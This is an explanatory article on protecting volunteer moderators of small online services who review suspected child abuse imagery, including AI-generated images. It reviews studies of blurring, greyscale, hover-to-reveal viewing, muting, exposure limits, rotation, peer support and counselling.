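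When an analyst at the IWF recognises an image as synthetic because she knows the child in it, she may already have seen that child's real abuse. She knows the scene is false, but also that someone is still using the child's image. She may find it as hard to view as a real photograph, or possibly harder.

A volunteer usually doesn't know the child and can't tell whether the scene is real. She can report the image without knowing, but she may wonder about it for weeks and never find out. The content can also be extreme. The IWF put 65% of the AI-generated videos it found in 2025 in the most severe of the three levels British law uses for abuse images.

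People can misjudge whether a coping strategy protects them. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, found that people who chose to view disturbing pictures blurred or in greyscale mostly believed this had softened the effect, but their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as other people's. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, found that imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the content didn't reduce the harm. Telling oneself "it's only AI" might fail in the same way, though neither experiment tested that.

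Without using illegal material, researchers could test whether not knowing if an image is real adds to distress. They could show volunteers legal but upsetting pictures and tell one group that all of them were photographs, another that all were AI-generated, and a third that nobody knew which were which. If the third group had the most unwanted memories, uncertainty would be adding to the distress. The test would still leave out the most troubling possibility for a real moderator, that a child needs help.

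### What one or two people can use

Most advice on protecting moderators assumes an employer with a team, a budget and its own software. The table shows which measures still work on a small service.

| Measure | One volunteer | Two volunteers | Moderation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Yes, if the software has it | Same | IFTAS has asked Mastodon and others to blur all reported media at first |
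| Greyscale | Yes, through the display settings of most phones and computers | Same | IFTAS has asked for it as the default view |
| Muted sound | Yes | Yes | IFTAS has asked for it as the default |
| Warning before viewing | Depends on what the reporter wrote | Whoever looks first can warn the other in words | Mastodon reports have a category and can include a comment |
| Limits on exposure | Partly, since suspected CSAM can't wait long | Yes, by sharing reports | No specific feature needed |
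| Rotation | No | Yes, by taking turns | Mastodon lets a moderator assign a report to herself |
| Peer support | Through outside groups | Yes | Happens elsewhere |
| Counselling | If she can find and afford it | Same | Happens elsewhere |

When IFTAS closed its scanning pilot, it asked Mastodon, Pixelfed, Lemmy and other developers to keep pictures on moderation screens blurred until the moderator hovers over them, then show them in greyscale, and show colour only after a click. Mastodon already lets members hide all media until they click on it. An administrator can use a harmless picture to test whether that setting also works on the report screen.

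### Experiments on blurring and greyscale

In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* tested greyscale and blurred images on Google's own moderators during their normal work. Each moderator saw ordinary images for two weeks, then either greyscale (76 people) or blurred images (37 people) for two more. According to Lewitzka and colleagues' account, greyscale increased positive feelings, but blurring reduced them because moderators found it frustrating. Neither changed negative feelings. No group saw ordinary images throughout, so other changes over the month could have affected the results.

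Das and colleagues compared six ways of viewing images. They paid online workers to sort nine pictures each into sexual, graphic, safe or other. Some workers saw the pictures unblurred, and others saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur. The rest started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, clear in small areas by clicking, or clear temporarily by hovering the mouse.

| Viewing method | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained by the job | Would feel burned out |
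|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% | 32% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% | 16% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% | 46% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% | 21% |

Hovering to reveal a blurred image was the best compromise, with the same accuracy as no blur and significantly lower exhaustion scores. Accuracy was slightly lower with the slider and clicking, but the differences could be chance. No method significantly changed how long people took. Clicking seems to have been tiring because people needed so many clicks to see enough of a picture.

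The exhaustion scores are predictions, since the workers had looked at only nine pictures, none of them CSAM, and had to imagine doing the job full time. The differences in their positive and negative feelings during the task were mostly too small to rule out chance.

Lewitzka and colleagues ran a larger test and found no benefit from greyscale or blurring. They randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 pictures, most of them disturbing, either unaltered, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Everyone then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever a picture came back to mind. Mood and anxiety changed similarly in all three groups, and the number of unwanted memories didn't differ significantly.

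The researchers then let 365 people choose how to see the pictures. Seventy per cent chose the normal version, and half of those gave accuracy as the reason. People who chose blur or greyscale had about as many unwanted memories as the others (8.8 on average, against 9.2) and rated them more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with.

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people fill in what they can't see. Participants who saw blurred pictures said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. This could be a particular problem with suspected abuse images, because a moderator who has just read "child abuse" in a report may imagine something worse than the blurred picture shows.

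Accuracy was almost the same in all three randomly assigned groups, at about 13.5 correct answers out of 14. But the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three answers wrong, and chose pictures that people could still identify when blurred. The results are therefore weak evidence about accuracy on harder images. Das and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy, which are a better warning for a moderator who has to judge whether someone looks 16 or 20.

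Lewitzka and colleagues applied the same blur to every picture, while Das and colleagues' best method let people decide how much of each picture to see. The benefit may come from having that choice, but nobody has yet confirmed this with a large sample and a measure of unwanted memories. No one has published a test of IFTAS's exact proposal, which combines hovering with greyscale.

Hovering suits volunteers because they only have to decide whether to report an image as suspected CSAM. Seeing a small part of it may be enough, and then they can stop looking. For video, *HateBuffer* (2025) reports that turning the footage into a cartoon reduced negative feelings in an experiment, but a cartoon filter would probably make age even harder to judge.

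### Sound and warnings

No experiment seems to isolate the effect of muting sound, but muting is easy and a moderator can turn the sound back on. It matters more as generated video spreads, since the IWF reports that offenders can now add cloned children's voices. Facebook gave its moderators options to blur images and mute videos in 2019, and Das and colleagues note that some moderators could decide from the text alone. Volunteers can try this too by reading the caption, the account's other text and the report before opening the file.

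A warning lets a moderator choose when to look. The woman with the 80-member server can finish putting her children to bed and close other windows before opening a report marked as possible child abuse. There is less reason to think the warning makes the image less upsetting. IFTAS wants moderation screens to clearly show the type of content and let moderators correct a wrong label, which would help the next person who opens the report.

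### Seeing fewer images

Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits on distressing content, and Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content and requiring breaks. The link between daily exposure and distress supports this, but neither team tested a limit or a rotation schedule.

Breaks may do little to relieve the strain of moderating. In *Awe versus aww*, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during some of their breaks. The researchers concluded that the build-up of negative feelings probably cancelled most of the benefit. The longer someone had been moderating, the worse the experience was.

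Moderators on a small service can best limit their exposure by not opening files unnecessarily. Blocklists and hash matching keep out some abuse material, though a poorly tuned classifier would add harmless images to check. If an account has posted many variants, the administrator can list the unopened posts by address and tell the hotline she hasn't viewed them. The list may be less exact, but a trained analyst can check the files.

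Two volunteers can alternate weeks, so that each has weeks without these reports. They should avoid checking each other's decisions by opening the same image, because that doubles the exposure. The best substitute for someone who moderates alone is to have another person take over the server during holidays or after a bad case, even if that person only closes registrations and answers email.

### Support from other people

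For *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 paid moderators who saw CSAM at work. Support from other people, especially coworkers, was one of the most important ways they coped. Eleven interviews can't show how much this support helps, but the finding fits Gauthier and colleagues' result that moderators who told fewer people about the work had worse symptoms.

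A moderator can get this support without sharing or describing an image. She can tell a friend that she had to report something terrible last night and hasn't slept. IFTAS runs chat groups where volunteers can talk to others who have made similar reports, although some survey respondents still felt isolated. These groups probably help most if a volunteer joins before she has a bad case.

Paid moderators learn to keep an emotional distance at work without losing normal reactions elsewhere, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 review. Volunteers often moderate on the same laptop they use for everything else, which may make that separation harder. A separate browser profile for moderation, or a rule against opening reports in bed, is an easy way to create some distance, though nobody seems to have tested either.

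The evidence for counselling is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. About 40% of all the moderators surveyed thought the service had improved their mental health. People who already felt worse may have been more likely to seek help, which would make the service look less effective than it was.

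Moderators who worried about the confidentiality of a support service were more distressed, whether or not they used it. Volunteers have no employer who might find out what they tell a counsellor, but most volunteer teams have no mental health support, according to IFTAS. Their members would have to find their own counsellor, and can ask at the first appointment how confidentiality works during a police investigation.
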